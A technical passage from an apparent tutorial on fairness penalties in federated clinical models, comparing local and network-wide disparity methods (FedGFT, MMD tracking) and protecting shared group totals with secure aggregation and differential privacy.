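| Women, good outcome | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 | −3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Men, good outcome | 4 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −12 | 12 | −0.55 | 0.70 |
| Women, poor outcome | 64 | 48 | 16 | 16 | −4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Men, poor outcome | 16 | 12 | 4 | 64 | −16 | 16 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

Subtracting the men's means from the women's gives $u = (0.60, -0.15)$ for good outcomes and $u = (0.60, 0)$ for poor ones. Each group has 100 patients, of whom 20 had a good outcome, so the weights are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Then

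$$v = 0.04 \times (0.60, -0.15) + 0.64 \times (0.60, 0) = (0.408, -0.006)$$

Suppose that at some point in training the score falls by 0.5 for each decade of age and rises by 2 for a shockable rhythm, so $w = (-0.5, 2)$. The women's mean score is 0.60 below the men's among patients with a good outcome and 0.30 below among the rest. The group penalty is $(w \cdot v)^2 = (-0.216)^2$, or about 0.047, and the hybrid penalty is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45.

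If each hospital had used only its own pairs, both penalties would have been zero. Within each hospital, women and men with the same outcome have the same mean age and the same share of shockable rhythms, so no choice of $w$ produces a local gap. The whole difference arises because most of the women are at hospital A, where patients are older. Such a gap can be detected only from the totals, and whether the network should remove it is a separate decision.

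With seven features, each hospital sends 4 counts and 28 feature sums, or 32 numbers, once. Since their scores are linear, Li and colleagues could have penalised the exact network-wide gap with very little extra communication. The hospitals would need to record features the same way and on the same scale. Li and colleagues standardised theirs with the mean and standard deviation of all the patients, which hospitals can also compute from sums. Totals are safer to send than records, although they can still reveal something about patients when a cell contains few of them.

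The individual penalty squares each pair's difference before averaging. Expanding the square leaves only sums of scores and sums of squared scores, so each site also reports the sum of squared scores for each cell. Vangapally, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar property in *Communication-Efficient Federated AUC Maximization with Cyclic Client Participation* to train directly for AUROC, which also depends on pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without. When their loss squares the difference in a pair, they can rewrite it so that no site has to build pairs across hospitals. For other pairwise losses, the sites have to share individual prediction scores.

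Totals also work for testing the model after training. If each site counts its correct and incorrect predictions by group and outcome, adding up the counts gives the network's true and false positive rates for each group. *FedFACT* (2025) defines both local and network-wide gaps from tables of such counts.

### FedGFT: exchanging totals in every round

The single exchange works only for linear scores. In a neural network, the sum of the scores is not a fixed function of the feature sums, so the hospitals have to exchange something in every round. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, found that this exchange can be very small. Their method is FedGFT (federated learning with globally fair training). The paper later appeared in a journal as Wang, Payani and colleagues (2024), but the figures below come from the 2023 version.

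The method applies to any gap of the form

$$F = \left|\frac{a}{b} - \frac{c}{d}\right|$$

where $a$ and $b$ are averages that involve only one group, and $c$ and $d$ are the same averages for the other. For the gap in true positive rates, $b$ is the share of all patients who are in the first group and had the outcome, and $a$ is the share who also got a positive prediction. Wang and colleagues call a measure "proper" if $b$ and $d$ do not depend on the model. Demographic parity and the gap in true positive rates are proper, and so, by the same reasoning, is the gap in false positive rates. Calibration, which asks how many of the patients predicted positive really had the outcome, is not. Its denominator is the number of positive predictions, which changes during training.

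For a proper measure, the hospitals can compute $b$ and $d$ for the network once, from counts. Site $k$ then works out its contribution,

$$F_k = \frac{a_k}{b} - \frac{c_k}{d}$$

Here $a_k$ and $c_k$ come from the site's own patients, but $b$ and $d$ are network-wide. Let $p_k = n_k/n$ be the site's share of all records. Theorem 5.1 of the paper states that the contributions add up to the signed network-wide gap, $\tilde{F} = \sum_k p_k F_k$, with $F = |\tilde{F}|$. The proof is a matter of adding fractions with the same denominator. If the penalty is some function $J(F)$, its gradient also splits by site:

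$$\nabla J(F) = C \sum_k p_k \nabla F_k, \qquad C = \operatorname{sign}(\tilde{F})\, J'(F)$$

The factor $C$ is a single number, and it is all that a site needs to know about the others' current predictions:

```
once: sites send counts; server computes b and d and sends them out
every round:
    server sends the parameters
    each site sends F_k, computed on its own patients
    server adds up p_k * F_k, works out C and sends it back
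    each site trains on: prediction error + lambda * C * F_k
    server averages the new parameters
```

$F_k$ differs from the site's local gap because of its denominators. In the two-hospital example, both local gaps are zero, but hospital A contributes +0.525 to the network-wide gap and hospital B contributes −1.125, which add up to −0.60, as before. These contributions are calculated from mean scores among patients with a good outcome, leaving out the model's intercept. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in general, neither kind of gap implies the other.

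With the simplest penalty, $J(F) = F$, the factor $C$ is just a sign. In the example it is −1, so the penalty pushes both hospitals to raise women's scores and lower men's. If training overshoots and women end up with the higher scores, the sign changes in the next round and the penalty pushes the other way. The unsquared formula printed in *FairFML* does not include this sign.

With a squared penalty, $C = 2\tilde{F}$, so the push also weakens as the gap closes. Wang and colleagues recommend this version because they found that it made training much more stable, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy or fairness. Applying the squared penalty to mean scores gives the hybrid penalty for one outcome. Two such terms, one for each outcome, give the full hybrid penalty for any kind of model.

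Wang and colleagues tested FedGFT, with the unsquared penalty, on three public datasets, none of them medical. They predicted income from census data in Adult, reoffending from criminal defendants' records in COMPAS, and smiling from photographs in CelebA. The sensitive attribute was race in Adult and sex in the others. They divided each dataset among ten simulated sites and repeated every experiment 20 times. During training, they used predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions so that small changes in the parameters would change the penalty.

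The table shows network-wide results, in percent, for the paper's most uneven division of the data. In local reweighting, each site gives its records different weights to balance the groups, without any exchange between sites.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, FedAvg | 79.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Adult, local reweighting | 79.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
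| Adult, FedGFT | 80.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS, FedAvg | 57.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| COMPAS, local reweighting | 57.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| COMPAS, FedGFT | 56.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| CelebA, FedAvg | 91.4 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| CelebA, local reweighting | 91.9 | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| CelebA, FedGFT | 88.9 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

FedGFT reduced every gap, and on Adult it did so without losing accuracy. On CelebA, with a more even division of the photographs, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.7%, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy "negligible" in general because it is within two standard errors of the best method, but this drop is larger than that. Local reweighting also closed the gap in true positive rates on CelebA slightly better than FedGFT in all three divisions of the data. The extra exchange is therefore not always worthwhile.

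In another experiment on COMPAS, each site has people from only one group, so local penalties cannot work. FedGFT reduced the demographic parity difference to 2.8 points with $\lambda = 10$ and 0.9 points with $\lambda = 100$, but accuracy fell from 62.5% to 53.0%, little better than random guessing. With mixed sites, FedGFT reached a difference of 0.4 points at 65.0% accuracy. Wang and colleagues give no FedAvg result for single-group sites, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss comes from the penalty and how much from dividing the data this way.

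### Comparing whole distributions with samples of scores

Totals give the groups' mean scores, and two groups can have the same mean but very different shares above a threshold. Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025), in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking*, penalise any difference between the two distributions of scores. They measure it with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which depends on a function $\kappa(s, s')$, called a kernel, that expresses how similar two scores are:

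$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{\kappa}_{11} + \bar{\kappa}_{22} - 2\,\bar{\kappa}_{12}$$

Here $\bar{\kappa}_{11}$ and $\bar{\kappa}_{22}$ are the average similarity of two patients from the same group, and $\bar{\kappa}_{12}$ is the average similarity of two patients from different groups. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

With the kernel $\kappa(s, s') = s s'$, the formula reduces to the squared gap between the mean scores. Other kernels also detect differences beyond the mean. In the earlier example, the women who recovered all score −2 and the men score 0 or −4. The kernel $\kappa(s, s') = -|s - s'|$, which is based on distance like the one in the experiments, averages 0 for two women, −2 for two men and −2 for a woman and a man. The squared MMD is 0 − 2 + 4 = 2, so this penalty detects a difference that the group and hybrid penalties miss.

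Rychener and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can be a weighted average of local penalties. Their proof uses two hospitals of equal size, each with equal numbers of women and men. Women at hospital A and men at hospital B have the same distribution of scores, while men at A and women at B share a different one. Across the two hospitals combined, women and men have identical distributions, so the network-wide penalty is zero. Within each hospital their distributions differ, so both local penalties are positive, and so is any weighted average of them.

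This is consistent with the exact penalty from totals, because the totals are not an average of local penalties. The hospitals add up signed contributions, which can cancel, and the server then squares the sum. Squaring at each hospital before averaging would fail on the same example whenever the two distributions have different means. Rychener and colleagues say that fairness measures based on averages split naturally between sites. That is true of the signed gap, but a site minimising the squared gap still needs information from the others, either $v$ or $C$.

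An MMD penalty needs more information, which the hospitals provide by sharing some of their patients' scores:

```
every round:
    sites send a sample of current scores from each group
    server pools them into two sets, S1 and S2, and sends both to all sites
    each site builds the function
        c(s) = average similarity of s to S1 - average similarity of s to S2
    each site trains on: prediction error
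        + 2 * lambda * (r1 * mean of c over its group 1
                        - r2 * mean of c over its group 2)
    server averages the new parameters
```

The function $c$ is high for scores more typical of group 1 and low for scores more typical of group 2, so lowering the penalty moves each group's scores towards the other's. The factors $r_1$ and $r_2$ correct for the site's mix of patients. The factor $r_1$ is group 1's share at the site divided by its share in the network. To compare only patients with the same outcome, the sites keep separate samples for each outcome, which makes four sets instead of two.

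The gradient is right on average at the start of a round, but the sites then train for many steps with the same $c$ while the scores it describes change. Suppose the kernel is $s s'$ and the gap in mean scores is 0.50 at the start of the round. If local training reduces the gap to 0.10, the penalty's gradient should shrink to a fifth of its original size, but the fixed $c$ keeps it at full strength, which may carry the model past equality. The error grows until the next round, when fresh samples correct $c$. This correction is the "function tracking" in the paper's title. Rychener and colleagues prove that training still converges and needs the same number of rounds and local steps as FedAvg, up to constant factors.

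FedGFT has the same weakness, because $C$ stays fixed during local training. Wang and colleagues found little difference between one, two and five passes through the local records per round. For a linear score, exchanging the feature sums once avoids the problem.

Rychener and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data in which the groups swap places between ten sites, much as in their proof. On these data, a perfect model has a large gap at every site but none across the network. As $\lambda$ increased, their method and training on pooled data both kept their accuracy, while local penalties pushed the model away from the right answer. They designed the test to make local penalties fail, so it shows that this failure can happen, but not that it is common.

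The methods' results are closer on real data. One test predicted high crime rates in American communities, with each state as a site. The new method beat local penalties and came close to training on pooled data, but so did FairFed. FairFed is an older method that combines local penalties with extra weight for sites whose local gap is close to the network-wide one. The other test used COMPAS, with three sites divided by age. Local penalties did about as well as the new method until the demographic parity difference had to fall below 0.1, and then they lost much more accuracy. The new method stayed competitive with pooled training down to about 0.05. With stronger penalties, its accuracy and fairness both got worse, which Rychener and colleagues attribute to noise in the samples of scores.

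They used 100 scores per group on real data and found that 50 were enough but 20 were too few. They describe the added communication as often negligible, which is right for a large neural network. For a logistic regression with seven features and an intercept, four sets of 50 scores contain 25 times as many numbers as the model, though this is still a tiny amount of data. Privacy is a greater concern in a hospital, because each number is one patient's score. In the *FairFML* data, only about 320 women had a good outcome, so a sample of 50 would include nearly one in six of their scores.

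Rychener and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored network-wide fairness penalties. FedGFT uses one, but they did not compare their method with it, so whether matching whole distributions works better than matching means remains untested in this setting. *Group Fair Federated Learning via Stochastic Kernel Regularization* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related penalty that measures how strongly the scores depend on the sensitive attribute. It approximates the kernel with random features, a short list of numbers computed from each score. This turns averages over pairs into products of sums, so in principle hospitals can go back to sending totals while still comparing more than the means.

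### What each method sends, covers and costs

For logistic regression, a single exchange of feature sums is the best starting point because it is exact and needs almost no communication. For a neural network, FedGFT with a squared penalty is the simplest way to cover all the pairs. Sharing samples of scores makes sense if the groups' scores differ in spread as well as in mean. Local penalties suit hospitals that cannot agree to share anything beyond the model, or that care only about gaps among their own patients.

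The figures in the table assume two groups, two outcomes and seven features.

| Method | Sent in addition to the model | Cross pairs covered | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local pairs (Li and colleagues) | Nothing | Only those within a site, about 1 in $K$ for $K$ similar sites | Misses differences between hospitals; noisy in small batches |
| Feature sums | 32 numbers from each site, once | All | Linear scores only; compares only means |
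| FedGFT (Wang and colleagues) | 4 counts from each site, once; then one number per gap in each direction, every round | All | Push goes out of date during local training; compares only means |
| Samples of scores (Rychener and colleagues) | 50 to 100 scores for each group and outcome, every round | All, estimated from the samples | Sampling noise; goes out of date during local training; reveals individual scores |

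## Protecting the group totals that hospitals send

If a hospital has only a handful of women with a good outcome, the totals it sends can expose details about one of them. Rychener and colleagues call exchanging group sizes "generally uncontroversial", which is reasonable for large groups but understates the risk for small ones.

### What a small total can reveal

In the earlier two-hospital example, hospital B had four women with a good outcome. Suppose it treats a fifth, and the network retrains its model with new totals a month later.

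| Hospital B, women with a good outcome | Patients | Age sum (decades above 65) | Shockable rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 4 | −3.0 | 3 |
| Second exchange | 5 | −1.2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |

The difference describes the new patient. She is 83, her heart rhythm was not shockable, and she recovered well. Anyone who knows that an 83-year-old woman had a cardiac arrest in the area that month may be able to identify her.

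A single exchange of group totals can reveal a patient's data. If a cell contains only one patient, its sums are that patient's data. If a hospital reports that no women had a good outcome, anyone who knows that a particular woman was treated there learns that she had a bad one.

The hospitals could withhold every cell with fewer than ten patients, but this can distort the gap. In the example, it would remove the four women at hospital B and the four men at hospital A who had a good outcome. The gap in mean score among patients with a good outcome would then appear to be −1.00 instead of −0.60.

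Even a published fairness gap can reveal a patient's group. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) study developers who have everyone's features but not their sex or race, and who can ask a compliance team for the demographic parity difference of any model. The developers submit two models that differ only in their prediction for one person. With 900 men and 100 women, switching that person to a positive prediction raises the men's positive prediction rate by 1/900 or the women's by 1/100, so the change in the gap identifies the person's group. If one group is small, the developers can recover everyone's group with far fewer queries than there are people.

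A server in a hospital network normally lacks the patients' features, so it could not carry out this attack directly, but a hospital's own developers could. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulated attack of this general kind, in which guessing the attribute from fairness metrics succeeded 81% of the time without protection and 49% with it. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

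### Secure aggregation: showing the server only the sum

Secure aggregation lets a server add up the hospitals' numbers without seeing any of them. In its simplest form, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One hospital adds it to its total, and the other subtracts it from its own.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have counts of 4, 7 and 9. A and B agree on 52, A and C on 18, and B and C on 31. The first hospital in each pair adds the number:

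- A sends 4 + 52 + 18 = 74.
- B sends 7 − 52 + 31 = −14.
- C sends 9 − 18 − 31 = −40.

The server adds these messages and gets 20, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel. Real protocols draw the secret numbers from a very large range, so that each message looks random on its own.

*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses secure aggregation to compute the network-wide gap in true positive rates. Each hospital calculates its contribution to the gap as in FedGFT, but the server receives only the sum. Secure aggregation can protect FedGFT and the feature sums in the same way, since both need only totals over all hospitals.

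Secure aggregation produces an exact total, so it does not reduce accuracy, but it protects only the individual contributions. If there are only two hospitals, each can subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. In a larger network, all but one of the hospitals could combine their counts to work out the remaining one. Two successive totals can also differ by one patient if the network-wide cell is small. *PrivFairFL* (2022) lists aggregated results among the possible leaks and therefore combines secure computation with differential privacy.

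Hiding each hospital's figures also makes errors harder to spot, and a hospital could report false fairness statistics. Researchers are studying defences, but *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) still assumes honest reports and notes that ruling out false ones would require proof that each site computed its figures correctly.

### Differential privacy: adding calibrated noise

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one patient. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one patient's record, and let $M$ be a procedure that publishes a result with random noise. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

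$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, including a patient can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. A common variant adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side, which allows Gaussian noise.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one patient can change the result. For a count, that is 1, and a standard choice is Laplace noise:

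$$\tilde{n} = n + Z, \qquad p(z) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\, e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$$

Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4 for $\varepsilon = 1$, whether the cell contains 15 patients or 1,500.

Suppose the model flags 60% of the women and 80% of the men who had the outcome, a gap of 0.20. There are so many men that their rate is almost exact. For the women, the network publishes noisy counts of flagged and missed patients, with $\varepsilon = 1$. Each woman appears in only one of the two counts, so the same $\varepsilon$ covers both. The errors below are approximate standard deviations.

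| | 15 women with the outcome | 1,500 women with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and missed | 9 and 6 | 900 and 600 |
| Error in the gap from noise added once to the network's totals | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| Error in the gap if ten hospitals each add their own noise | 0.2 or more | 0.002 |
| Error in the gap from chance in who the patients are | 0.13 | 0.013 |

With 1,500 women, the noise hardly matters. With 15, noise added once is smaller than the uncertainty from having so few patients, but if ten hospitals each add their own, the error is as large as the gap. Secure aggregation helps here too, because if the server never sees the separate counts, the network needs only enough noise to protect the sum. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, all the noise is ten times as large, and the gap for 15 women becomes meaningless. In material on its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*,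 the US standards agency NIST warns that noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias.

Feature sums need more noise than counts. Suppose the hospitals standardise seven features and cap each at three standard deviations from its mean. One patient can then change the count by 1 and each of the seven sums by up to 3, for a total of 22. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in each number has a standard deviation of about 31. In a cell of 15 patients, this noise shifts each feature's mean by about two standard deviations, which makes the mean useless. For the roughly 320 women with a good outcome in the *FairFML* data, the shift is about 0.1 standard deviations, which may be acceptable.

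Privacy loss adds up over repeated exchanges. If a network publishes totals in ten rounds with $\varepsilon = 1$ each, the simplest guarantee for the whole training run is $\varepsilon = 10$. This is another reason to prefer a single exchange of feature sums where the model allows it.

Adding noise to the gap itself is usually worse than adding it to the counts. With the standard method, the noise must be large enough for the worst case, a group with only two members. For 1,000 people and $\varepsilon = 1$, the median error is about 0.35. Hamman and colleagues fit the noise to the actual group sizes. By their formula, the median error falls to 0.07 if the smaller group has 100 people, but rises to 0.41 if it has 15. Their main illustration on the Adult census data uses $\varepsilon = 100$, which gives almost no formal protection.

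Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, analyse a network in which every site adds its own noise. To estimate the proportion of people in each group, a site with $n_s$ training records adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma_s = \frac{4\sqrt{2\log(5/\delta_s)}}{n_s\,\varepsilon_s}$$

For $\varepsilon_s = 1$ and $\delta_s = 10^{-5}$, this is 1.4 percentage points at a hospital with 1,500 training records and 14 points at one with 150. The server can give the noisier estimates less weight.

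Xue and Yu's method then searches for the decision thresholds that satisfy demographic parity. Publishing a count for every candidate threshold would require a lot of noise, so each site counts scores in a tree of intervals, from wide to narrow. One person affects only one interval at each level, and about ten levels are enough for 1,000 thresholds. Xue and Yu also divide the model's extra error into four parts, which come from the difficulty of the prediction task, making that task private, enforcing fairness without privacy, and making the fairness step private. Their theory assumes that all sites draw their records from the same population, which hospitals generally don't.

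### How fair federated methods handle privacy

In *FedFair*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2021) aim to estimate fairness without infringing privacy. Each site computes the difference between two groups' average prediction loss for one chosen outcome, and the server averages these differences. If $N$ sites have similar data, the average has $1/N$ the variance of a single site's estimate.

The tests used public datasets, none of them from hospitals, with records split at random among 10 to 50 sites. With logistic regression on Adult, the gap between groups in the share of people correctly classified for the chosen outcome fell from 0.17 with FedAvg to 0.03, and accuracy stayed at 83%. Limiting each site's gap separately reduced it only to 0.14. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.21 to 0.05 and accuracy fell from 68% to 67%.

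Chu and colleagues' privacy claim is weaker. They argue that the numbers each site sends reveal nothing about how its data are distributed, but the server receives every site's gap without secure aggregation or added noise. At a hospital with only one woman who had the outcome, that gap depends directly on her record. Secure aggregation would fix much of this, since the server needs only the average gap. The estimate would still be unreliable when hospitals differ, because an average of local gaps can miss a network-wide gap, as it would in the two-hospital example.

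Rychener and colleagues share individual scores, so each score needs its own noise. They show that, on average, noise $\xi$ has the same effect as replacing their measure of similarity, the kernel $\kappa$, with a smoother one:

$$\tilde{\kappa}(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\kappa(s, s' + \xi)\right]$$

If the kernel and the noise are both Gaussian, the new kernel is a wider Gaussian. The penalty still compares the groups' distributions but is less sensitive to fine differences between them.

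This result is elegant, but the blurring can be severe. If the scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, Laplace noise with $\varepsilon = 1$ has a standard deviation of 1.4, more than the whole range. With a Gaussian kernel much wider than the range of scores, the penalty is roughly proportional to the squared gap between the groups' means. Hospitals can compute that gap from totals with far less noise, so under strong privacy there is little reason to share scores. The main experiments added no privacy noise, so they don't measure the effect of this blurring.

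*FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) protects only the sensitive attribute. Before training, each site randomly changes some people's recorded group. With two groups, a label stays correct with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. This mixing makes the groups look more alike. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a true gap of 0.20 between groups of equal size appears as about 0.09. The paper's formula ignores group sizes, but the gap shrinks more when one group is smaller. If one group is 10% of patients, only 23% of those labelled as members belong to it, and the gap appears as 0.04. Hospitals know the probability of a change and can correct for it, but the correction also magnifies chance errors.

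The table shows their results on Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute and six sites. The second column assumes two age groups.

| $\varepsilon$ | Labels left correct | Gap, FedAvg | Gap, FedPF | Accuracy, FedPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 84.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 83.7% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 83.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.88 | 0.40 | 84.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 84.5% |

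Accuracy barely changes, but the gap falls substantially only when $\varepsilon$ is 10 or more. At that point almost every label is correct, so the attribute has practically no protection. With stronger privacy, FedPF's advantage over FedAvg is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 0.2. Another method has a smaller gap at each of the two strictest settings, although the abstract claims that FedPF has the lowest discrimination of all tested methods even under strict privacy. The headline reduction of 42.9% comes from a different dataset, tested without privacy protection.

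### When a hospital lacks the sensitive attribute or may not use it

A hospital that does not record race or sex cannot fill in the cells. If it sends nothing, the network-wide gap describes only the other hospitals' patients, which can hide a disparity completely. If hospital B in the example did not record sex, only hospital A's data would remain, and the gap there is zero.

Such a hospital can still train with the penalty. If the score is linear, the hospital can compute the penalty from the other hospitals' totals, without group labels of its own. However, the penalty may not suit its patients if they differ from those elsewhere.

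Guessing the attribute from other information, such as a patient's name or address, is riskier. Hamman and colleagues cite evidence that such proxies often underestimate bias. Wrong guesses put patients in the wrong group, much as the random changes in FedPF do, but nobody knows how often the guesses are wrong, so the result can't be corrected.

Sometimes a hospital has the attribute but may not share it or use it freely. If even group totals must stay on site, the hospital can still apply a local penalty. Makhija, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning*, add a fairness term at each site and keep the model's final layer and some other parameters local, so that averaging does not bring in bias from other hospitals. This method needs no group totals but has the usual limits of a local penalty.

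In finance, where rules often bar developers from using protected attributes, Hamman and colleagues describe compliance teams that hold the attributes and answer questions about fairness. A hospital could similarly have a separate team compute the feature sums once and send them through secure aggregation, with noise if the cells are small. The developers would never see a patient's group, but they would still train with a penalty based on it, so the hospital would have to check whether its rules allow that.

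## Deciding whose disparity to reduce: each hospital's or the whole network's

A penalty on pairs within each hospital reduces the local gaps, while a penalty built from the network's totals reduces the network-wide gap. A model can have small local gaps and a large network-wide gap, or the reverse, so the hospitals have to choose which to reduce or look for a method that limits both.

### Equal treatment at every hospital can add up to a gap

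Wang and colleagues give the example of a college with two departments, each standing for a site.

| | Women applying | Women accepted | Men applying | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Department B | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| Whole college | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

Each department accepts women and men at the same rate. The college as a whole accepts 26% of the women and 74% of the men, because most women apply to the department that rejects most applicants. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

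A clinical model's true positive rate can also differ between women and men across the network when it doesn't differ at any single hospital. Suppose a model catches 60% of the patients with the outcome at hospital A and 80% at hospital B, for women and men alike. If 90 of the network's 100 women with the outcome are at hospital A, and 90 of its 100 men with the outcome are at hospital B, the model catches 62% of the women and 78% of the men.

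Opposite local gaps can also cancel out. If a model favours women at one hospital and men at another by the same amount, the network-wide gap may be zero while patients at both hospitals face a biased model. Wang and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that the size of the local gaps doesn't limit the size of the network-wide gap, or vice versa. For any number below 1, some combination of model and data has local gaps of zero and a network-wide gap at least that large, and another combination has the reverse.

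A short calculation separates the two effects. Let $r_{1k}$ and $r_{2k}$ be the rates for the two groups at hospital $k$, and let $q_{1k}$ and $q_{2k}$ be the shares of the network's group 1 and group 2 patients who are at that hospital. For true positive rates, only patients with the outcome count. The network-wide gap is then

$$G = \sum_k q_{1k}\,(r_{1k} - r_{2k}) + \sum_k (q_{1k} - q_{2k})\, r_{2k}$$

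The first sum is an average of the signed local gaps. The second arises because the groups attend different hospitals. In the college example, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.48, which is the whole gap. Swapping the groups' roles can change the two sums but not the size of the total.

If all the local gaps are zero, the second sum is zero when the groups are distributed across the hospitals in the same way or when the rates are the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 is too strict because it requires equal rates at all sites for the network-wide gap to stay at zero under every weighting of the sites. For example, if two departments each have as many female as male applicants, and one accepts 20% of each group while the other accepts 80%, the overall gap is zero under any weighting.

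### How far the two gaps can differ

Wang and colleagues also give a limit on the network-wide gap that hospitals can calculate before they train anything. For demographic parity, let $b_k$ and $d_k$ be the shares of hospital $k$'s patients who belong to group 1 and group 2, and let $b$ and $d$ be the same shares for the network. The heterogeneity coefficient is

$$H = \max_k \left| \frac{b_k/d_k}{b/d} - 1 \right|$$

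This compares each hospital's ratio of women to men with the network's ratio and keeps the largest relative difference. For the gap in true positive rates, the shares cover only patients with the outcome. If no local gap exceeds $\alpha$, then

$$\text{network-wide gap} \le \alpha + H$$

In the college, the overall ratio of women to men is 1. Department A's ratio is 9, a difference of 8, and department B's is 1/9, a difference of 0.89. The coefficient is the larger of the two, 8, so the bound limits the gap to 0 + 8. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound does not constrain it here.

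The bound is informative only when the hospitals have a similar mix of patients. In a network with equal numbers of women and men, a hospital with 52% women gives a coefficient of about 0.08, provided no other hospital is further from an even split. If every local gap is at most 0.02, the network-wide gap is then at most about 0.10. A hospital with 60% women raises the coefficient to 0.5. At two women for every man, it reaches 1 and the bound no longer limits the network-wide gap.

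Hospitals can tighten the bound in two ways. First, they can calculate the coefficient $H$ with the groups in either order and use the smaller value, since the proof works both ways. Second, they can keep group 2's overall rate, $r_2$, which the last step of the proof replaces with 1. This gives a limit of $\alpha + H r_2$. If group 2 is men, a model flags 10% of them, and $H$ is 0.5, the mix of patients can add at most 0.05 to the demographic parity difference, instead of 0.5. The improvement is smaller for true positive rates, which are usually much higher than 10%.

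A high coefficient is only a warning, because it depends on how patients are distributed across the hospitals and not on the model. The network-wide gap may still be small if the model's rates are similar at all the hospitals.

### What an average of squared local gaps measures

Hospitals that penalise only their own gaps in effect minimise a weighted average of squared local gaps, $\sum_k p_k g_k^2$, where $g_k$ is hospital $k$'s gap and $p_k$ is its weight. In the college this average is zero, so the penalty would do nothing to reduce the overall gap of 48 percentage points. The average leaves out the second sum in the formula for $G$.

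A penalty on each hospital's disparity also penalises opposite gaps that cancel across the network, as in Rychener and colleagues' two-hospital proof, and training may sacrifice some accuracy to reduce them. That accuracy is wasted if the aim is network-wide fairness, but the penalty is working as intended if the aim is to treat patients fairly at the hospital where they are.

In *GLOCALFAIR*, Meerza, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three sites, where a model has the same true positive rate for men and women overall but different rates for men and women at each site. They argue that for a brain tumour detector shared by several hospitals, the local gaps matter more, because each hospital will use the model on its own patients.

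### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

In most networks, the two gaps partly overlap. *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) splits them into three components. It measures disparity by mutual information, which is how much, in bits, a prediction reveals about a person's group. This is zero if the prediction reveals nothing. With two groups of equal size, it is 1 bit if the prediction fully reveals the group.

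Write $A$ for the group, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $S$ for the site. The network-wide disparity is $I(A;\hat{Y})$. The local disparity, $I(A;\hat{Y} \mid S)$, is the average of the sites' own disparities, weighted by size. Hamman and Dutta show that

$$I(A;\hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad I(A;\hat{Y} \mid S) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

None of the three components can be negative. Their examples concern loans at two sites, with equal numbers of men and women overall.

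| Component | Customers | Who gets a loan | Network-wide disparity | Local disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Same mix at both sites | All men, no women | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant | 90% women at one site, 90% men at the other | Everyone at the mostly male site, nobody at the other | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Masked | Same mix at both sites | Men at one site, women at the other | 0 | 1 bit |

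The component is called redundant because the decision and the site carry the same information about a customer's sex. In the masked case, the decision reveals the customer's sex only to someone who also knows the site.

To separate the components in real data, Hamman and Dutta hold fixed how often each group gets a positive prediction overall and how each group is spread over the sites. The unique disparity is the smallest local disparity compatible with both. Subtracting it from the network-wide disparity leaves the redundant part, and subtracting it from the local disparity leaves the masked part. The college's disparity of about 0.17 bits is entirely redundant.

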